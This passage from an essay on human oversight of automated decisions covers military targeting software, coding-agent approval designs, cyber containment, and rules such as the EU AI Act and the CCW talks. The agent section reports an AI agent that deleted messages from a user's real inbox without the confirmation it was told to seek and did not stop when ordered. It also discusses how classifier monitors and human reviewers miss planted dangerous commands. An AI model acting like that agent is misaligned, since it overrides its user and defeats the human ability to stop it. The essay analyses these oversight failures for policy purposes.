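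Amoroso and colleagues argue that the reported practice in Gaza violates this duty. If officers spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, while the army knew that about one target in ten was wrong, then Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it could not lawfully attack. In their view, this also breaches the rules on distinction and proportionality. Human Rights Watch more cautiously concludes that Israeli forces would be violating the laws of war if civilians were harmed because those forces acted on the tools' output without sufficient scrutiny or additional information.

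The virtual certainty is easy to confirm. If each target has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then among *n* targets:

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that at least one target is wrong is already 99 per cent for 44 targets, so an officer who approved dozens a day would almost certainly have approved a wrong target on most days.

But this argument would also rule out almost every large air campaign, since even with an error rate of 1 per cent, a campaign against 1,000 targets is virtually certain to include a mistake. The better argument is that the army left out checks it could have made. If the sources are right, 100 analysts could have examined everyone on Lavender's list for ten minutes each in about eight working days, and nothing suggests that most junior militants had to be killed within the week. A lack of time is therefore a weak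 defence for leaving out the checks. The five-second minimum that ARI proposes for human decisions would not have helped, since the officers already took 20 seconds.

Analysts can use the time that software saves to think longer about each target, as defenders of fast targeting can argue, or to process more targets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose that a target took 100 minutes at that ratio, and that software cuts the collection from 97 minutes to seven. An analyst could then spend 93 minutes on analysis, or she could keep to three minutes and process ten targets in the time that one used to take.

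CSIS's account of Maven looks more like the second use. The number of targets US forces could strike in a day rose tenfold. In an exercise, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If each cell had to handle 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, the large one would have 24 person-hours per target and the small one about 14 person-minutes. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", which may be true, but it gives no error rates to support this. The time saved can improve commanders' judgement only if they don't use all of it to strike more targets or cut staff.

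War on the Rocks suggests using the software to improve the checks, for example by having a second AI system look for reasons to reject each target. Palantir's new tools seem to do something similar. A program that compares the date of a target's file with recent satellite images could have warned reviewers about Minab while taking little of their time. They would still have needed time to investigate its warnings, and if it had flagged 200 of 1,000 targets, they would have had 200 warnings to investigate before the first strike.

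Another reply is that the final approval is only the last of many checks. Twenty seconds may be enough for an officer to confirm a file that analysts have worked on for weeks, which is roughly how the IDF describes its process. This holds if the analysts' work was about the same target, is still up to date and reaches the person who approves the strike. According to the sources, the earlier check of Lavender was a sample of a few hundred people. The army learned from it how often the program was wrong, but not which of the other names on the list were mistakes. At Minab, an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but that information never reached the people who prepared the strike.

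B. defended Lavender by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Nobody has published how often Israeli analysts are wrong without the software, so he may have been right about individual decisions. But the number of mistakes also depends on the length of the list. Analysts with a 15 per cent error rate would misidentify seven or eight people on a list of 50 senior commanders, while a program with a 10 per cent error rate misidentifies 3,700 on a list of 37,000.

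The share of Lavender's suggestions that reviewers rejected would best show whether the reviews in Gaza were adequate. If one in ten suggestions was wrong and the reviewers rejected almost none, they were not catching Lavender's mistakes. If they rejected about a tenth, and mostly the mistaken ones, the IDF's description of its analysts as independent would be much more believable. The army's records might also show which intelligence the analysts opened before they approved a name, and whether commanders assessed the expected civilian deaths for each strike.

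For Iran, the Pentagon would have to disclose how many people reviewed the first 1,000 targets, when the school was added to the list and whether anyone looked at an image taken after the wall went up. A slower campaign might have made no difference if reviewers had several days and did not look, but if they wanted to look and ran out of time, the order for an overwhelming assault would be much more to blame. Testing the claim that Maven frees time for judgement would require a broader comparison of how long analysts spent examining each target, and how often they were wrong, before and after its introduction.

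## AI agents that ask for approval

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools. The person supervising it doesn't know in advance how many decisions she will face, because they come up as the agent works, whereas officers who check a target list know roughly how many targets are on it. Most published data are about coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer.

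If a programmer asks such an agent to fix a bug, it works in a loop:

1. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or deleting a file.
2. The surrounding software checks the action against its permission rules, which may allow it, forbid it or require approval.
3. If the rules require approval, the programmer sees the action and allows or denies it.
4. The model receives the result or the refusal and chooses its next action.

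The agent asks the programmer to approve or reject a single action, but she may not be able to tell what it would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformed or absent review by users had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, users approved requests that did not make the effects clear, and in 80, they had let the agent act without asking (a few reports involved both).

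### If the user is slow

An agent that needs approval for each step normally waits for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as the shared logic of the major agent platforms, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The human therefore has no time limit, but the agent's work stops until they decide. A programmer who goes to lunch may come back to find that the agent stopped two minutes after she left, which gives her a reason to approve quickly next time or to turn off approval requests.

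Other agents present a plan before they start, and some of them treat silence as consent. By default, the coding agent Devin waits 30 seconds for feedback on its plan and then proceeds, according to documentation from its maker, Cognition. The user can tell it to wait for approval instead. When Cognition announced version 2.1, it described a different rule, under which Devin waits only if it is unsure about its plan. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that the coding agent Jules will eventually approve its own plan if the user navigates away.

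A plan with a timer is a veto design, because the agent goes ahead unless the user stops it in time. If the timer is set to 30 seconds, someone who reads 240 words a minute can just finish a 120-word plan, with no time left to think about it. The consequences are usually milder than with Patriot's automatic mode, because the user can still stop the agent later and the first steps of a coding task are often easy to undo. The user's real deadline is the first step that can't be undone, but the plan may not show which step that is.

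Silence can also count as a refusal. In Cursor, another coding tool, the agent may ask to switch to a mode in which it only plans, without editing anything. According to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, this request expires after 15 seconds. If the user is in another window, the software reports to the agent that she rejected the switch, and the agent continues without the planning step. The automatic refusal therefore skips a precaution, even though refusal sounds like the safe default.

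Under supervision, the agent acts without asking, and the user watches and can interrupt. If she reacts too slowly, the action will already have happened. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the display changed so quickly.

The agent also has to obey when a person interrupts it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work against fast agents, especially once the agents have taken irreversible actions.

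*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers combine approval requests with limits set beforehand and reviews of the agent's work afterwards, so they may still catch a mistake after a missed request.

### How often users approve and interrupt

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan is probably easier to judge than a command because it is about the user's own goals, and it arrives before the user has turned to something else. But many of the rejections may just be requests to change a detail.

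Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

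Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each step. That is plausible, although they may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), while 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions therefore improve the work without preventing any harm.

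The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often find that the agent has finished. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns took more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The agent also stops to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. These stops are valuable because the user doesn't have to notice a problem first, but they help only if the agent asks when uncertainty is warranted.

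Neither publication reports how long users looked at each request. Yan measured this in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The first group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

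| Design | Requests per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 60% |
| AI model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 120 s | 54% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 s, including the rules | 40% |

People who were asked to approve every action took about eight seconds over each and still allowed 40 per cent of the actions they had not requested. Some may have wanted what the assistant offered, since 88 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they approved 32 per cent of the unrequested actions, including about a third of the requests to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Nothing real was at stake, so people may be more careful with their own files.

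The third group did worst, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed most decisions, and the members then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. Some members joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison with the other groups less reliable.

### Telling careful review from careless review

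An approval rate of 97 per cent may reflect careful review rather than rubber-stamping. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous and the rest are wanted. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent of them, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would approve 100 per cent. The rates are almost the same, although only the first reviewer catches the dangerous requests.

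Planted errors are a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment, where destroying a file would have done them no harm, so programmers protecting their own code may well do better. Testers who click quickly also get through more requests, so their larger share of the later answers could partly explain the decline over a session. Anthropic also used the study to support one of its own new features. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that the result is hard to dismiss.

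Reviewers' behaviour gives weaker evidence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers spend no more time when the agent's work becomes more complex, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Experienced reviewers may also get faster because they recognise safe commands, so these signs need checking against planted errors. The three researchers also warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge their staff.

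*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates three measures: how well people think they checked the agent's work, what they visibly did to check it, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect. Its experiment recorded participants' eye movements during six programming tasks, some with an obvious defect, some with a hidden one and some with none. Only the third measure shows whether the review worked, because a programmer can open every file, feel thorough and still miss the defect.

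### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows with use, because working with agents weakens the abilities needed to oversee them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator must still take over when it fails.

They argue that an agent's user has to pursue her own goal and check the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them, so she turns to shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also argue that as the user does less of the work herself, her skills fade and she loses track of the situation. Finally, developers may treat her hasty approvals as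 signs of success and train the next agent on them, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The evidence for the first steps is good and agrees with laboratory findings on automation bias. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots or from people's own reports. We can infer little about reviewing code from an experiment that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The testers who caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session may have been tired or bored, and could have recovered by the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

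They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which suggests that they do adapt, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they stop the agent at the right moments.

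Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make users think at important points, for example by having them record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Agents could also submit related changes together for a single review. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output.

If the agent waits, having the reviewer record a view first only adds delay, but a 30-second timer would leave no time for it. Such measures may be unpopular, because early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Breaks and rotation are less affected by this problem, and they help even when the reviewer is too tired to notice that her judgement has got worse.

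### Fewer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited. It argues that a guard program that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five. This result comes from modelling, not an experiment with people.

The catch rates from Anthropic's study show how this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If it asks about all of them, a tired user who catches 5 per cent of the dangerous ones stops 0.5 on average. If a filter selects 20 actions for approval, including eight of the dangerous ones, a user still fresh enough to catch 17 per cent stops about 1.4, but the two dangerous actions the filter missed go ahead without review. If the user did not tire, asking about everything would be better, because she would stop 1.7.

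The person approving actions does badly in every version, so Anthropic no longer relies mainly on her. In *auto mode*, a second machine-learning program checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user about individual actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend it to most of its Claude apps.

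Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Auto mode also allowed the other 11 per cent of planted commands, and a user can stop a wrongly allowed action only if she happens to be watching. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

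Choosing the right actions to ask about is also not enough. In Yan's experiment, the AI model asked users about all seven actions they hadn't requested and only three of the other 11. This selection was close to ideal, but users blocked no more of the unrequested actions than the group that had to answer all 18 approval requests. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't test the main benefit of asking less. It does suggest that people also need help to see why an action deserves attention.

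For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval requests show whether an action can be undone, and that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach, because an agent refused permission to delete a folder with one command could otherwise ask to do it with another.

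Reversibility is a promising basis for choosing which actions need approval. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would have to ask only four times. However, the estimate relies on Claude's own classification, and some reversible actions do harm before anyone reverses them. Designers can reduce the number of requests further by having the agent write drafts, do trial runs or move files to a recycle bin, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes. The user can then decide after the action, when she can see what it did.

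### Cyber defence

In cyber defence, attackers determine how quickly defenders must act. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation. This average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one hour later in 2026 and one minute by 2028.

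If a company installs security updates once a month, a newly disclosed flaw stays unpatched for about 15 days on average. That was fast enough when attackers took a year to exploit a flaw, but now the first attack may come two weeks before the update. The figures exaggerate the danger to any single company, because they are based on the first attack anywhere, and attackers never exploit most flaws. The projections also depend on a short, very steep trend continuing.

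The article argues that AI can cut the time needed to notice and understand an attack to almost nothing, while a person who has to approve the response takes as long as before. But software can contain the attack immediately and leave the rest of the response to a person.

Containment means, for example, cutting a laptop off from the network or suspending an account. An analyst can undo either within minutes. Wiping the laptop may destroy work for good. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the damage an attacker would do while a person decides, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Acting automatically is worthwhile if:

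*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose that one alarm in ten is real and that an attacker would do $50,000 of damage during a half-hour review. Waiting for the review then costs an average of $5,000 per alarm. If disconnecting the laptop after a false alarm keeps one employee offline for half an hour, at a cost of $50, disconnecting it immediately costs an average of $45 per alarm, so the software should do so. If wiping the laptop after a false alarm destroys $20,000 worth of work, wiping it immediately costs an average of $18,000 per alarm, so the software should wait for a person to decide.

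Once the laptop is offline, the attacker can no longer use it to reach other machines, so the analyst may have hours rather than minutes to decide whether to wipe it. The fast automatic action has given her more time to decide, much as an automated car gives its driver more time by stopping when the driver hasn't responded.

Containment that is easy to reverse can still do harm. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records for ten minutes could hurt someone, and reconnecting them would not undo the injury. The company or hospital therefore has to decide in advance which machines the software may isolate by itself and which it may isolate only after reaching a person.

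## Rules on time, and decisions taken in advance

A hospital can take as long as it likes to decide in advance which machines its software may disconnect. Governments can regulate weapons similarly, by having people settle the hardest questions before anyone uses the weapon. They can also set a minimum time for the human's decision, or require organisations to make human oversight effective and leave it to those organisations to provide the time.

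### A five-second minimum

In a 2026 policy paper for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Jacqueline Viteznik proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles. Commanders could waive it for operational need. It would exempt systems that intercept munitions in flight, such as Trophy, which protects tanks from incoming rockets and reacts within milliseconds.

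The effect of the rule depends on what happens when the five seconds are up, which the proposal does not specify. If the attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, she would have at least five seconds to stop it. If the attack needs her approval, she could already take longer, so the rule would only keep her from approving sooner. This would prevent reflexive clicks, but she could spend the five seconds waiting for the button to become active. UN Regulation 157 gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond in most cases, and requires the car to stop if they don't.

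In ARI's opening example, a naval officer has five seconds to judge a recommendation to attack a fast boat, made with 94 per cent confidence. She can read the number, but she has no time to ask, let alone find out, what lies behind the other 6 per cent, whether the intercepted signal really comes from the boat in the satellite image, or whether the software's training data included this type of hull seen from this angle. At 240 words a minute, she could read 20 words in that time. She might notice a glaring error on the screen, but she could not check anything the screen doesn't show.

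ARI takes its lower limit of about three seconds from the driving experiments, which support it only in part. The drivers also had an easier task. They could see the road and had to work out where the other cars were and how fast they were moving, whereas the naval officer has to judge what an object is from data that software has already interpreted. But an officer who has watched the same boat for an hour may need less time than a driver who has just looked up from a phone.

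The upper limit of ten seconds comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat. According to ARI, people did this significantly worse when the positions on their displays arrived about ten seconds late. They did worse because the information was old, which isn't a problem for an operator who thinks for ten seconds while her screen keeps updating. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have had better information if it had waited.

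ARI concedes that the Tornado case does not prove that five seconds would have helped. The crew reportedly had about a minute, so a five-second rule would have changed little. The rule might not even have applied, because Patriot had reported incoming missiles in both shootings and the proposal exempts the interception of incoming munitions. If the exemption depends on the computer's classification, an aircraft misclassified as a missile would lose the protection of the rule. Congress could restrict the exemption to systems like Trophy that engage only munitions, but a Patriot crew would then need a waiver to fire at a real ballistic missile without delay.

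Viteznik raises the main military objection, which is that US forces that have to wait five seconds will be at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. She replies that US forces already cope with delays, because data often arrive late and communications fail, and that even Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors some time to intervene. Her reply is only partly convincing, because a deliberate delay adds to the unavoidable ones, and she puts the time that Aegis and Patriot leave in the "low single-digit seconds", which is mostly below her own minimum.

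A better reply is that waiting five seconds often does little harm. A boat at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in that time and 1.2 kilometres in a minute, so unless the boat is about to fire, the officer in ARI's example could probably take a minute. For drones fighting each other at close range, even one second could be decisive, and commanders would presumably use the waiver.

An inspector can check compliance with the rule from a log, and the rule would prohibit attacks that follow a recommendation instantly. The Pentagon could find out how much time people need to verify a recommendation by planting false ones in exercises, as Anthropic did with its testers, and measuring how long trained operators take to catch most of them. That time would almost certainly differ from weapon to weapon.

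### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires effective oversight without specifying how long it should take. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
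- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

How much oversight the Act requires depends on a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If software identifies someone remotely by biometric data, such as a face on a street camera, the Act forbids anyone to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Because the rule prescribes a task instead of a number of seconds, a faster computer does not shorten the time the check needs.

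Article 14 could apply to the program in the power-line example, because the Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The operator can stop the program, as Article 14 requires, but she has ten minutes to veto its action and needs 14 to find out whether she should. A regulator could argue that this is not effective oversight. The company could reply that she understands the program, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The regulator has the better argument, because Article 14's list describes what effective oversight must include and doesn't replace the general duty. A stated minimum time would remove the room for dispute that the Act now leaves.

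The provision on automation bias is modest, because a person can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it. The drivers in Volvo's experiment knew their car's limits, and some still hit the obstacle.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not cover purely military targeting software. The article is not yet in force for civilian systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems in listed areas such as hiring and electricity supply, and the later date to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

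### What makes oversight effective

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes what real-time oversight needs in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It does not interpret the law, but it helps to fill in what "effective" could mean. It adopts four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues:

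- the system gives the operator a means to intervene and override it;
- the operator has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions;
- the operator has agency, which includes real freedom to override;
- the operator has *fitting intentions*, meaning that she actually wants to prevent harm and treat people fairly.

EDPS separately asks organisations to give reviewers enough time, which is not on this list. How much they need depends on the task. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

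Poland's employment service shows how an organisation can satisfy the formal requirements and still prevent oversight. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices. Many processed them without reviewing them properly because management's targets rewarded volume. A longer minimum time per case would have helped in both countries only if managers had also accepted fewer completed cases and more overrides.

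Giving operators more time also does little to change their intentions. The EDPS cites a European Commission experiment in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals worked with a fair AI system, a biased one, or none. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and often put the company's interests before fairness.

The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a decision-support system as if it acted autonomously when operators rely on it heavily. An employer could then no longer defend a weak check by saying that the system only advises. It is hard to tell when reliance is heavy, since a high approval rate alone does not prove it.

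The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom the EDPS quotes, argue that lawmakers often add a human to a system without specifying the human's role. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they distinguish nine roles, such as correcting errors, bearing responsibility, protecting the dignity of those affected and slowing the process. They want lawmakers to choose the role and then design the job for it, because a careless combination of people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds".

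Their approach shows that ARI's proposal is ambiguous about the officer's purpose. If she is there to slow the pace of attacks, a five-second wait does so slightly, even if she checks nothing. To correct errors, she needs another source of information, enough time to use it and superiors who accept a refusal. A rule for that role would specify what she has to check, much as the AI Act does for biometric matches. For a building, it could require someone to look at a recent image, which might have exposed the error at Minab.

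### "Appropriate" human judgement in US policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". ARI still described it as current US policy in 2026. Because the directive is an internal policy, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

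The directive defines autonomous weapons to include those that operators can override, if the weapons can also attack without further input (quoted in Devitt, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2023). A weapon that gives its operator a veto therefore counts as autonomous, however long the operator has to use it.

ARI objects that the directive does not define judgement, so an operator who has only scanned a recommendation might satisfy it. The phrase is vague, but it has to cover both a missile interceptor that reacts within seconds and a drone that can circle for hours, and no single length of time would suit both. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) cites the directive's more specific requirements that trained operators readily understand the system, get clear feedback on its status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Meeting these requirements could shorten the time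 an operator needs to decide.

The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. This keeps a decision from remaining in effect indefinitely, but it doesn't give anyone longer to think during the attack.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

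Drafts such as the December 2025 text of the CCW GGE (2025) use the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood suspects that some states found the older term too political. The new term does not specify when a person has to exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records that the chair asked whether people could do so before a weapon selects its target, and what should determine the timing. Turkey later answered that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use and creates no new legal standards, according to another UN transcript.

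According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report of the talks affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text, which no longer mentions ethical considerations or the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

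Predictability matters especially for decisions taken in advance. If a commander decides in the morning what a weapon may attack in the afternoon, her decision is worth little unless she can foresee how the weapon will apply it. An earlier draft, which Wood quotes, required that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable" to the people responsible for using it.

In November 2026, a review conference of the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. It instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In a UN General Assembly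 committee a month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

The talks concern autonomous weapons. Software that only proposes targets to a person falls outside this category, even if she approves each one within seconds. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not directly address the reported practice in Gaza. The EDPS's suggestion to treat heavily used advice as automation would help to cover such software, but it addresses only civilian systems.

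### Why Sharkey rejects a short veto

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted the engineers' levels of automation to weapons. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, judges five arrangements:

| Level | Arrangement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
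| 2 | A program lists targets, and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target, and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target, and a human has a restricted time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

Sharkey objects to level 4, the veto design, because a short veto period leaves no time for doubt and reinforces automation bias. Sharkey also argues that, because the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it, the design undermines the law's presumptions in favour of protecting civilians.

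A longer timer would resolve only his objection about haste. With an hour to veto, an operator could examine the target properly, but the weapon would still attack if she lost her connection or fell ill. If the weapon needed her approval to attack, it would not attack in those cases. When an attack on people or buildings can wait, there is little reason to choose a veto design.

Sharkey's rejection of level 3 is harder to defend. He relies on an experiment by Cummings with Tomahawk missiles, in which people made more mistakes when the computer's recommendation was wrong. If he means the one with the printed sheets, it supports him only weakly, for the reasons given earlier. The students in it also chose among several rated candidates, which looks more like his level 2. The boundary between the two levels can also disappear in practice, since an officer who receives a list of one target is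 nominally at level 2 but effectively at level 3. Sharkey himself warns that people may simply accept the top entry of a ranked list.

Sharkey requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area and enough time to deliberate on each target, and he makes no exception for defence against incoming missiles. No crew can meet these conditions during a salvo of ballistic missiles. A country that accepted them would have to give up defences like Patriot's automatic mode or admit that they are not under meaningful human control. People who want to keep such defences under human control therefore have to look for that control in decisions made before the attack.

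### Deciding before the deadline

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish prior control from *real-time control*, which a person exercises while the problem is occurring. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Their example of a limit set in advance is Goalkeeper, a ship's gun system that can fire at missiles by itself. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

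People decide more in advance with some weapons than with others. When a submarine crew fires a guided torpedo at a particular ship, the torpedo carries out the crew's decision. An intelligent sea mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, so the people who laid it chose the type of ship but not the particular ship. With an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat, people have decided much less in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues say there is no clear boundary and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

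People who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about the situation. A simple formula shows how quickly a decision can go out of date. Let *t* be the time since the decision and *T* the average time between changes that would have altered it. If such changes occur at random and at a steady rate:

chance that the decision is out of date = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

Suppose such a change occurs every 500 hours on a stretch of open sea and every two hours in a city. A decision that is one hour old is out of date in 0.2 per cent of cases at sea and in 39 per cent in the city. A commander who accepts a 5 per cent chance that a decision is out of date could let it stand for about 26 hours at sea but only about six minutes in the city. These numbers are invented, and real changes often come in bursts, for example when people flee a neighbourhood. But the difference helps to explain why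 limits set in advance work well for Goalkeeper and would work badly for an armed robot in a busy street.

Several failures described earlier came from decisions that were out of date or had never suited the place. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles did not suit Iraq, and the record of the school in Minab was years out of date. If such records expired unless someone confirmed them, an analyst would have been required to look at the site again before the strike, though under pressure to finish the list she might have confirmed the record without looking.

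Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend taking as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments. They also had eight soldiers work with robots in a virtual search-and-rescue mission. Some said human control was important but should not increase their workload, for example by making them approve many of a robot's actions. Others felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of their sight. The test was small and measured impressions, but it suggests that people still need information during the mission even when limits are set in advance.

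### Advance directives for machines

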